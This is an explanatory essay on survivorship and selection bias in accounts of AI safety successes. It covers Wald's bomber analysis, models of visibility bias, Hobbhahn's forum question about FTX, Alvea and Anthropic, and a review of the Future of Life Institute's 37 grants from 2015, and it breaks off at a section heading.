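# Survivorship and selection effects in accounts of what AI safety work has achieved

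## How missing failures distort a record of success

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it. Accounts of what it has achieved are usually impact narratives, which credit a project, person, organisation or field with having changed outcomes. These narratives often appear in retrospectives, which are reviews written afterwards of what a piece of work achieved. Their writers have to rely on the evidence they can find. They can find more about a research group that still exists, with a website, a list of papers and staff who remember what happened, than about one that folded after eighteen months and may have left only a broken link.

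Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect. The cases one sees have passed through a filter that is related to the question one is asking. Survivorship bias is the selection effect in which only the cases that lasted or succeeded remain to study. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of research on trauma care, where the data leave out everyone who died before reaching the trauma unit. The best-known illustration is a story about bombers. The popular version is less reliable than its fame suggests, but the underlying mathematics applies to AI safety projects almost unchanged.

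### Wald's bombers

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which did calculations for the American military. *Selection bias and bombers* (Cook, 2008) gives the usual account of his work on bombers. The British asked Wald where to add armour to their planes. After looking at the records of damage, he told them to armour the areas with no damage, because the records covered only the planes that had come back. Holes in those planes showed where a bomber could be hit and keep flying, so the undamaged areas were the ones where a hit had been fatal.

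In other tellings the generals are American. Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the story beyond Wald's own technical memoranda and two short, vague mentions of aircraft vulnerability in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had run the group. Casselman attributed most of the rest to "plausible reconstruction". He softened that judgment in a postscript, because the statistician Stephen Stigler had pointed out a later note by Wallis. In it, Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts showing the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed hits in combat fell evenly over the whole plane. A witness therefore supports the central part of the story, though he was writing more than three decades after the event. No witness describes the scene in which Wald corrects the generals and they take his advice.

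Wald's memoranda nearly disappeared. Around 1980 Wallis brought a box of loose wartime papers to Phil DePoy at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. DePoy read everything and kept only the memoranda, which the Center reprinted that year as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Until then nobody had published the work outside the military, although analysts had used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

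What Wald wrote is mostly algebra. He supposed that an analyst knows how many planes went out, how many came back, and how many hits each returning plane had taken. The hits on the lost planes are unknown. Suppose also that enemy fire accounts for every loss and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*, however many it has already taken. Then only a fraction *q* of the planes hit once will return, only *q*² of those hit twice, and so on. Turned round, each plane that returns with two hits stands for 1/*q*² planes that took two hits. Add these up and the total has to equal the number of planes that took any hits at all:

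*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + … = 1 − *a*₀

Here *a*₀ is the share of all planes that returned with no hits, *a*₁ the share that returned with one, and *a*₂ the share that returned with two. In Wald's first example, 400 planes set out and 320 return without a hit. Another 32 return with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five, which leaves 20 missing. Solving the equation gives *q* of about 0.85, so each hit brings down a plane roughly 15% of the time. This estimate takes into account the missing planes, which nobody could inspect.

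Wald proved that damage to returning planes cannot, by itself, show both where hits fall and how deadly they are, so finding a plane's weak part takes more information. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hole on every returning plane is in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look exactly the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, Wald needed separate information about where hits fall, such as the known spread of the enemy's guns, or a test in which gunners fire dummy bullets at a plane and someone records where they land.

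Wald's worked example shows how that outside information helps. The engines make up 35 of a plane's 130 square feet, or 27% of the target, but took only 39 of the 202 hits on returning planes, or 19%. Combined with an overall survival rate of 0.85 per hit, this gap implies that a hit on the engines downs the plane 39% of the time, against 5% for a hit on the fuselage. Wald made these figures up to illustrate the method, although people often retell the engine result as a discovery. Casselman went slightly too far in writing that Wald had nothing to say about what the military should do, since Wald wrote in the last memorandum that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor".

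Wald could do all this because he knew how many planes had set out and had an independent idea of where the hits should have been. Readers of success stories about AI safety usually have neither kind of information.

### From visible successes to a success rate

The denominator is the number of attempts of a given kind, successful or not, and the base rate is the share of them that succeed. If a funder backs 50 projects and 10 of them work, the denominator is 50 and the base rate is 20%. An impact narrative will typically describe some of the 10 successes without mentioning that the funder backed 50 projects.

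How far off can the resulting impression be? A small model helps. Suppose a share *s* of projects succeed. A success becomes visible to a later author with probability *a*, and a failure with probability *b*. Out of all the projects, then, a share *sa* are visible successes and a share (1 − *s*)*b* are visible failures, and so

visible success rate = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose 20 of 100 projects succeed, and nine in ten successes are visible (*a* = 0.9) but only three in ten failures are (*b* = 0.3). An author who searches carefully and reports honestly will find 18 successes and 24 failures, and will conclude that 43% of projects succeed when the true rate is 20%.

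The distortion is easier to calculate using odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The visible odds equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, the visibility of successes relative to failures. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 4 and successes are three times as visible as failures, so the visible odds are 3 to 4. The bias depends only on the ratio *a*/*b*. If nine-tenths of all records vanished at random, the estimate would be noisier but not biased.

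This is Wald's formula under other names. Put the engines' share of the target in place of *s*, and the chances of surviving a hit on the engines and a hit elsewhere in place of *a* and *b*, and it gives the engines' share of the holes on returning planes. Wald knew the true share and wanted the survival rates. Someone assessing AI safety has the visible share and wants the true one, which means finding *a*/*b* from some other source. Without it the visible rate pins down very little. A visible rate of 43% fits all of these cases:

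| How visible successes are, compared with failures | True success rate |
|---|---|
| Half as visible | 60% |
| Equally visible | 43% |
| Three times as visible | 20% |
| Nine times as visible | 8% |

The relative exaggeration is also greatest when success is rare. If successes are three times as visible as failures, a true success rate of 60% looks like 82%, while a true rate of 2% looks like nearly 6%, almost three times the true figure. Speculative research is closer to the second case, since most people expect most of its projects to fail.

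Many real projects only half-succeed, and a famous success is more visible than a modest one, so *a* is an average over very different cases. Sometimes, as in grant rounds, an assessor has the complete list of projects but can't tell how some of them turned out. The assessor should then give a range.

### Four filters between a project and its reputation

The gap between *a* and *b* comes from several places, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

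Funding is the earliest filter. Most ideas for AI safety research never become projects, because nobody pays for them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Unlike the other filters, this one operates before anyone knows the outcome. The success rate among those 60 projects will be accurate for funded projects but a poor guide to how often ideas of this sort work in general, because reviewers picked the 60 for their promise. It also can't show whether the reviewers picked well, since that would require knowing what became of the applicants they turned down.

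Survival also affects the record, because organisations that close stop updating their websites and their staff move to other jobs. Some leave a post-mortem. *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, a collection on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, includes one from January 2018 for Arbital, a website for explanations that hosted early writing on AI alignment. But other founders may be too tired or embarrassed to write one, so the failures that get written up are probably not typical of failures in general.

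Failures can go unreported even while a project is running or shortly after it ends. A researcher who spends six months looking for signs of deception inside a language model and finds nothing has little to publish, and may not feel like answering the funder's follow-up survey either. Similarly, someone who takes a year out to retrain for AI safety work, gets no offers and goes back to web development has few reasons to announce it, and a good reason not to, since it could hurt their next job application.

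The last source of distortion is the memory of whoever writes the history. An author asked which alignment research mattered will readily think of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, because developers have used it in well-known chatbots. A line of work that produced five papers and no successors won't come to mind, so the author never looks for it, even though no one has hidden the papers and all five are still online.

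The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose that survival, reporting and memory each let through 90% of the successes that reach them and 60% of the failures. None of the three looks alarming alone, but together they let through 73% of successes and 22% of failures, a ratio of about 3.4. A true success rate of 20% would then look like 46%. An author who corrects carefully for one filter, say by following up with everyone who ignored a survey, still has to correct for the other two.

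### Learning the wrong lessons from successes

People who study successes usually want to count them and also to learn what the winners did, so that others can copy it. Missing failures cause a different kind of error in those lessons than in the count.

A strategy can be common among successful projects without making success more likely. In the earlier example of 100 projects with 20 successes, suppose 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures worked closely with an AI company. Then 16 of the 80 projects that followed this strategy succeeded, as did 4 of the 20 that didn't, so the success rate was 20% in both groups. Someone who interviewed only the successful projects might recommend the strategy to the next project, because they couldn't discover that the failures had followed it just as often.

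In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that a risky strategy with no effect on average performance can look beneficial when only the survivors are observed. In an invented example, a hundred cautious research groups each achieve a middling result, scored as 0. A hundred bold groups each stake everything on a single idea, and half score +10 while the other half score −10. Both kinds of group average 0. If the groups at −10 then close, an observer a few years later finds cautious groups averaging 0 and bold groups averaging +10, and advises everyone to be bold. Denrell's abstract lists concentrated allocation of resources among the practices that look better than they are for this reason, and an AI safety organisation with one big research bet fits that description fairly well.

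The argument shows how the error arises but not how large it is in any given field. That depends on how many failures are missing from the record.

Denrell got the idea during a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, as Marina Krakovsky (2004) reported for Stanford's business school. The speaker described people who were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell realized that people also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since without them they would give up or run out of other people's money long before the losses got large. Denrell attributed at least half of the problem to missing data about failures, as unsuccessful firms close or change their approach, and the rest to psychology. Even when people see both successes and failures, they call a gamble visionary if it paid off and reckless if it did not. Some people don't see a problem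 at all. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had examined failures, they replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

Warning readers that the examples are hand-picked would probably not be enough. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. One group saw five startups worth over a billion dollars, each with a founder who had graduated from college. Another saw the same five companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded such a company, with a dollar at stake. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of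 those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples.

The 857 people in the analysis who saw examples had all correctly answered questions checking that they knew the examples were one-sided. Their bets still shifted in the direction of the examples, and most were at least fairly confident in those bets. A grant-maker who has spent ten years in AI safety knows many more cases than someone earning fifty cents for a task about startups, and might be better at discounting one-sided examples. Even so, a sentence of caveats at the top of a list of successes seems like weak protection against this bias.

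Lifchits and colleagues describe one situation in which a sample of successes can support a conclusion. If a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than among all attempts, then attempts with that feature succeed more often than those without it. Suppose 80% of the 20 successes worked with an AI company, but only 50% of all 100 projects did. Then the success rate is 32% for projects that worked with a company and 8% for those that didn't. This doesn't show that working with a company caused the difference, since stronger teams may find it easier to get a company's attention. And finding out how common a strategy was among all attempts requires some information about the attempts that failed.

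Researchers don't need to find every failure. When successes are very rare, they can collect every success, take a random sample of the failures, and correct statistically for the difference in sampling rates. But the sample has to come from a list made while the failures could still be found. Medicine tries to ensure that such a list exists by registering drug trials in advance.

### When failures are more visible than successes

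The formula also holds when *a* is smaller than *b*. If the two numbers in the earlier example are swapped, outsiders hear of three in ten successes and nine in ten failures. They see 6 successes and 72 failures from the 100 projects, so the true success rate of 20% looks like 8%.

Some AI safety work plausibly fits this pattern. An adviser who talks a company out of a risky release may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company has little wish to publicize how close it came. A tester may find a dangerous flaw that the developers quietly fix before launch. If a safeguard prevents an accident, journalists have no accident to report, and often no one can be sure it would have happened. But if the adviser fails, the public can see the release and whatever follows.

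Missing records can make some kinds of work in a field look more successful than they are and others less, and this distorts comparisons between them most. For example, published research and confidential advice might both succeed 20% of the time. If research successes are three times as visible as research failures, and advice failures are three times as visible as advice successes, then research appears to work 43% of the time and advice 8%. A funder who compared the two records would move money from advice to research, even though both succeed equally often.

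## Published lists of AI safety successes and how their entries were chosen

On 26 April 2022, Marius Hobbhahn posted the question *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's members fund AI safety or work on it. Hobbhahn observed that people in the movement often remind each other that ambitious projects will probably fail, yet most of the people he knew or had heard of who had started one were doing well. His examples were Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; Anthropic, an AI company whose founders worried about the dangers of AI; and Alvea, a vaccine startup.

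Hobbhahn considered several explanations: such projects might be less risky than everyone thought, people in the movement might be better at them than expected, it might be too early to tell, or he might not know about the failures.

Missing failures alone might explain what he saw. If one in five ambitious projects succeeds, but four in five of those he had heard of were successes, then the true odds of success are 1 to 4 and the visible odds are 4 to 1. Successes would have to be sixteen times as visible as failures. That would be a huge gap in a survey, but it seems quite possible for word of mouth. Many people had heard of a cryptocurrency billionaire, while perhaps only friends and former colleagues know about a startup that folded in its first year. One person who answered, posting as Justis, had failed several times and had felt an urge not to mention it, in case doing so made another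 failure more likely.

### What became of the three examples

FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than seven months after Hobbhahn's post. A court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The fraud was already under way when Hobbhahn named him as a success, so Hobbhahn's judgment was wrong when he made it, though hardly anyone could have known.

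In a follow-up post in May 2022, *EA needs to understand its "failures" better*, Hobbhahn wished for a podcast interview with one of the "10 invisible Sam Bankman-Frieds", people who had tried to become billionaires and failed. This was a good idea that would have helped account for unsuccessful attempts, but he assumed that Bankman-Fried himself was a success.

The collapse also damaged AI safety work directly. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, had begun paying for AI safety projects that year and collapsed with the company, leaving the future of those projects uncertain. A team from FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, had also led a large investment round in Anthropic in 2022. Two of Hobbhahn's three examples were therefore financially linked. Linked projects are weaker evidence than the same number of separate ones because a single source of money can make several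 of them appear to be doing well at once.

Alvea is harder to score. The company started in late 2021 to develop a vaccine against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 that could be stored at room temperature. According to its closing announcement, it went from founding to a Phase 1 trial of a new drug, the first stage of testing in people, faster than any startup before it. It stopped developing the vaccine while the trial was still following up its participants, because the pandemic had changed and the case for a large impact had weakened. Early results on how well the vaccine worked were also disappointing. Alvea spent another year looking for a better use of its methods, then announced in November 2023 that it was closing and returning its remaining money to investors.

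About 50 people had worked at Alvea. Some of its vaccine technology may still be in use at other companies, and it helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit that does early research on drugs and vaccines. Alvea did something very difficult at record speed, but it never supplied the vaccine it had worked quickly to develop. It would therefore count as a success if measured by trials, but not if measured by people protected from disease.

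Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. When Hobbhahn posted his question in April 2022, Anthropic had no product on sale. It now employs more than 5,000 people. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a price that valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, though its value has since fallen towards $1 trillion. Few people could have predicted this degree of commercial success when Hobbhahn posted his question.

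Whether it is a success for AI safety is disputed. The day before the shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center also said that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

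The signatories have very different views on AI. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin, who runs his own AI company, also signed. They can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what a safe company would do instead, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about which standard Anthropic failed to meet.

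Anthropic rejects the charge. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful AI development can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete to be safe. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson claimed that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic weakened this policy.

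The company and its critics disagree about how the world would be different if Anthropic had never existed. The company's account is that other developers have taken precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The critics say that Anthropic has helped bring self-improving AI closer and that its reputation has made people less worried than they should be. A high share price can't settle this disagreement, because it is evidence only for the commercial half of the spokesperson's claim, that a company with Anthropic's reputation can make money.

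In April 2022, all three of Hobbhahn's examples would have counted as successes. By the end of 2023, only Anthropic was still doing well. Today, someone who credits Alvea for its trial and Anthropic for its growth would count two successes, while someone who wants proof that a project made the world safer and accepts the charges against Anthropic would count none.

This doesn't show that ambitious projects usually end badly, because Hobbhahn picked people who were doing well at the time. When anyone scores the same three again, the total can only stay at three or fall. The list leaves out any project that was struggling in April 2022 but did something important in 2025. Measuring how projects fare over time requires choosing them before knowing how they are doing, and then following all of them.

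### How entries get onto a list

Hobbhahn drew on memory for a short forum post, but people who compile longer lists usually follow a rule for what to include. That rule largely determines what readers can learn from the list.

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology with yearly highlights from 2013 to 2023, has different inclusion rules for different kinds of event. It lists events rather than successes, but someone writing a history of the field could easily use it as a record of progress. Its compilers say they tried to include every launch of an organisation, and that they included most of the AI safety grants made by Open Philanthropy, a major funder. They were more selective about commentary published since 2000, favouring pieces that were notable or had changed the discussion in some community.

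An article qualifies for the list by having changed the discussion, so nobody can use the listed articles to estimate how often articles do that. An organisation qualifies when it opens, before anyone knows how it will turn out, so a researcher could look up what happened to each one and calculate how many survived. The result would miss only the groups too obscure for the compilers to have noticed, a much smaller gap than the one for articles. The grants would also be a reasonable starting point for studying one funder, since the compilers left some out for being small or recent, not for having failed.

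The highlights alone aren't enough for this calculation. They list more than fifteen organisations starting up between 2013 and 2021, but only one closing by the end of 2023, the FTX Future Fund. The compilers' notes on what they included, which they describe as partial, mention launches but not closures. Someone who read only the highlights would get the impression that organisations in the field almost never close.

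Even with a complete list of grants, an assessor would have to decide which ones worked. The highlights for 2017 include $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. A supporter might have called this a success at the time, since it tied a leading AI developer to a funder that cared about safety. By 2021 Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its attitude to safety. The highlights for 2023 note that some people saw the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defeat for AI safety. The grant would look quite different in retrospectives written in 2017, 2021 and 2023.

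One answer to Hobbhahn's question did report successes as a share of all attempts. Karolina Sarek said that Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, mostly in fields other than AI, had been launching about five a year. Out of every five, she said, two were on course to match or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields, two had made progress but stayed small or had unclear results, and one had closed within two years without achieving much.

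This is far more informative than a list of the programme's best charities. It gives a success rate of 40%, or at most 80% if every charity in the middle group eventually proves itself. But the programme was judging its own work, and the estimates of cost-effectiveness could be too high. The total may also leave out some attempts. Another respondent had joined a Charity Entrepreneurship cohort to set up a nonprofit that would campaign for a new tax, and never got it going. If the programme counts only the charities it launched, that attempt isn't included.

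Other forum users have tried to correct the record by collecting failures. Michael Dickens did so in *What are some high-EV but failed EA projects?* (2022), where "high-EV" means that a project was worth trying given its chances and possible benefits. *What are the most ambitious EA projects that failed?* asked for an attempt at a comprehensive list of failed, successful and abandoned projects, or for anecdotes if nobody could manage that. The poster suspected that their own estimate of the "hit rate" was too high.

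A list of failures shows that some projects fail, but like a list of successes, it doesn't show how many projects were attempted. Combining the two lists doesn't give a reliable success rate either. The answers to Hobbhahn's question named at least ten failed projects, and counting ten of them with the three successes in the question gives a success rate of 23%. But Hobbhahn had asked for failures, so the number he received depended mostly on who read the forum that week and was willing to reply. If he had asked for more successes, the same readers might have produced a rate of 90%.

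### What a list of successes can prove

One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that AI safety work has never achieved anything, however many other projects failed. A list compiled only to answer that claim can reasonably leave out every failure.

The case does have to be well documented, however. Suppose 200 projects each urge AI companies to adopt some precaution, and none has any influence. If there is a 5% chance that a company adopts each precaution soon afterwards for its own reasons, about ten of the projects will look like successes. Someone could publish those ten as a list with accurate dates, and every entry would be a coincidence. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to estimate how many coincidences to expect when the only evidence for a success is that the company acted after the project. The number hardly matters if there is direct evidence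 of influence, such as an executive's emails showing that the project changed the company's decision.

A list of genuine successes can also set a minimum for the field's success rate. If a compiler can document 12 successful projects, and the field has had no more than 600 projects, then at least 2% succeeded. The true rate could be much higher, since some successes may be confidential or forgotten. This calculation needs an upper limit on the number of projects, but doesn't require knowing how the others turned out.

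Some defenders of these lists care less about the success rate than about whether the money was well spent, and their argument on this point is stronger than it might seem. If a field has spent $1 billion in total and one of its successes prevented $5 billion of harm, the spending was worthwhile even if every other project achieved nothing. This is the hope behind hits-based giving, the practice of funding many likely failures for the sake of a few large successes. The argument requires knowing the total cost, but not the number of projects.

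It also assumes that the projects missing from the list did no harm, or at least less than $4 billion of it. Hobbhahn's examples give reason to doubt this. Bankman-Fried did serious harm, and if Anthropic's critics are right, one of the most prominent organisations to come out of the AI safety movement has made the world more dangerous. Funded projects can do harm as well as waste money, so leaving out failures can hide large harms as well as many projects that achieved nothing.

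A list of successes can't show whether a field is getting better at what it does. Suppose a list has 5 successes from one five-year period and 15 from the next. The number of successes tripled, but if the number of projects rose from 50 to 300, the success rate fell from 10% to 5%. Comparing two kinds of work by counting their famous results has the same problem, because the kind with more results may just have had more attempts.

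A funder also cannot tell from a list whether to back the next project. Hobbhahn pointed out in the follow-up post that people often decide by multiplying the value of success by its probability, and that the obvious estimate of that probability is the base rate. If a project costs $3 million, would be worth $10 million if it worked, and has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is $2 million and the funder should turn it down. If missing failures make that 20% look like 43%, as in the earlier example, the expected value appears to be $4.3 million and the funder wrongly accepts the project.

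## The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants of 2015

Unlike lists made from memory, a grant competition can supply a record of every attempt, drawn up before anyone knew the results. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, named the 37 teams it had chosen in the first formal grant competition for AI safety research. Most had not started work. The list is a complete grant portfolio, meaning every grant a funder made in a stated round, so a project that later failed would still be on it.

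### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Most of the money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million in January 2015 after a conference the institute organised in Puerto Rico. The institute set aside about $6 million of it for this round. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Tegmark announced the 37 winners in *And the winners are…* (2015) and said they would get about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money.

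About one applicant in eight won a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second stage. The institute gave the total as $7.1 million in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) but gives it as $6.5 million on its archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. One figure may be for planned payments and the other for actual payments.

The portfolio covers only the projects that won funding. Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it could not share the rejected proposals, and some strong applicants had dropped out before the final selection. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure to keep budgets small might help explain why some leading institutions withdrew and why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's most capable AI systems.

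Chance and personal taste probably played a part in the first cut. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second stage. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy's impression was that they would not have advanced without his support. Four of the ten won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a rate of 40% compared with about 50% for all proposals at that stage. Ten proposals are too few to prove much, and Amodei presumably argued for the best of the doubtful cases. Still, a panel without him would probably have chosen a slightly different set of 37 proposals to fund.

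Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped. They are weak evidence, because Amodei was one of the reviewers, and reviewers' approval doesn't show that a project later produced anything useful.

A low success rate would not show that the panel had chosen badly, either. The institute's call for proposals allowed high-risk research if the potential payoff was also very high, which is consistent with hits-based giving.

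### Open Philanthropy's review after a year and a half

Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel made most of the judgments in Open Philanthropy's April 2017 review, and both had taken part in the process they were judging. Dewey had helped the institute run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact with the institute during the round. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and said that it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

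Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without this competition. Dewey had "relatively low confidence" in these judgments. The two groups make up 13 of the 37 projects, or 35%, but that share has a wide margin of error when applied to other grants.

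Six of the remaining projects dealt with policy and strategy. After a brief look, Open Philanthropy doubted it would have wanted to fund any of them directly, and thought it somewhat likely that at least some would have gone ahead without the grants. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, and it thought they would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The last two grants it described went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to SPARC, a summer programme for gifted high-school students. It expected both to be valuable and had since made its own grants to them. Eight projects got no verdict, or more if any of these groups overlap.

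The review therefore doesn't divide the grants into 13 successes and 24 failures, since two of the 24 got a favourable verdict and at least eight got none. Much of the doubt about the policy and effective altruism projects was over whether the grants had changed anything, and a grant can change nothing even when the research is excellent.

The review names very few projects because Open Philanthropy wanted to share its rough impressions of the round without unfairly damaging anyone's reputation. This was considerate, since a careless sentence from a major funder could ruin a small research group, and Dewey might have been less frank if every grantee could look up their own verdict. But without the names, outsiders can't check how the four favourites turned out. Open Philanthropy could have kept the names private for ten years and then released them.

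The review also shows how much a success rate depends on the standard. About eight of the 37 projects would have fallen below the bar for funding without Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy read those eight teams' first-year reports and concluded that six projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a success rate of 75%, compared with 35% of all 37 projects if Dewey's 13 count as successes, or 11% if only the first four do. There is no reason to think that the eight marginal projects were better than the others. A project can go fairly well for a year, by its own team's account, without being one a funder would have chosen to support.

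Even the effect of Open Philanthropy's own grant became less certain. In 2015 it thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won funding from the competition without its grant, but by 2017 it found it plausible that the institute would have funded some of them anyway by cutting the budgets of others.

Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on the wider field. Stuart Russell, a grantee, had urged the US National Science Foundation to include language like the institute's in a call for proposals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had contributed to either. Lempel thought taking part in the competition had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the time.

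### What became of the grantees

The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round by the end of 2016, although its list includes a working paper and a technical report. It credited papers to 18 of the 37 grantees, and five of those 18 account for nearly half the list. Four of the 19 grantees with no papers had grants for workshops or teaching and were not trying to produce any.

Open Philanthropy had come to worry more that researchers might describe their work as AI safety to win a grant and then do what they would have done anyway. Paper counts also wouldn't reveal this problem, because such a project could publish a great deal without adding anything to the field.

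The Future of Life Institute's public record of results seems to stop in late 2016. Its archive page still describes a workshop planned for that autumn as a future event. Most of the grants had another year or two to run, so the record does not cover the period in which many of the papers probably appeared. Evidence of how the projects ended has to come from other sources, and it is much easier to find for some grantees than for others.

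The largest grant, of $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. By the end of 2016 the centre had held workshops, and the Future of Life Institute credited the grant with two papers. One was Bostrom's analysis of what happens when AI developers share their work openly. The other, a collaboration with Google DeepMind, was about designing AI systems that don't learn to resist interruption, and it drew a lot of press coverage. The centre belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. This grant was about a fifth of the total money. Counting it as a success rather than a failure therefore raises the success rate by about 20 percentage points if grants are weighted by size, but by less than three if all 37 count equally.

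Russell's project at the University of California, Berkeley, was about AI systems that work out what people want by observing them. A 2016 paper from the project introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goals while the machine is still learning them. Open Philanthropy then helped Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and two other grantees from 2015, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, joined as investigators. The competition may have helped bring them together, but Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI and could probably have found money for a centre anyway.

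AI Impacts, a small project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, got $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, its founder, Katja Grace (2015), expected this and a smaller grant to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The institute credited the grant with no papers, but AI Impacts had planned to publish its findings as web articles, which a count of academic papers leaves out. Grace later led large surveys asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people, and these became some of the most widely quoted forecasts on the subject. The grant was very good value if it helped keep the project going until those surveys.

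Only two of the 37, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, also led projects in the institute's second competition, whose ten winners Conn (2018) listed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Ermon received $100,000 and Evans $225,000. The other 35 could be absent even if the institute was satisfied with their work, because the second round was much smaller and concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do), and many of the earlier grantees may not have applied.

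Most of the 37 are less well known in AI safety. The institute had recorded the following for eight of them by the end of 2016:

| Grantee | Purpose of the grant | Recorded results |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Software that comes with proofs that its probabilistic reasoning is correct | No papers |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | A model of which AI safety work to fund first | A workshop talk and some informal models |
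| Seth Herd | Whether AI with brain-like motivation would keep its goals as it learned | No papers |
| André Platzer | Easier safety proofs for AI in cars and aircraft | One paper and major additions to a theorem-proving program |
| Bas Steunebrink | Testing self-modifying AI through experience instead of proof | Three papers |
| Michael Webb | Tax and subsidy policy for a fully automated economy | No papers |
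| Daniel Weld | Planning systems that avoid harmful side effects | One article for a news site |
| Michael Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI researchers | Two papers and a one-day workshop |

"No papers" here covers only about the first 16 months of projects that could run for three years, so it would be unfair to count Aiken, Herd and Webb as failures. Steunebrink's three papers are also weak evidence of success unless other researchers built on them. The missing information is how each project ended and whether other researchers used the results. Someone could probably recover much of it by searching the teams' later publications and writing to them, which might take a few weeks for 37 teams.

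### The famous grants and the full list

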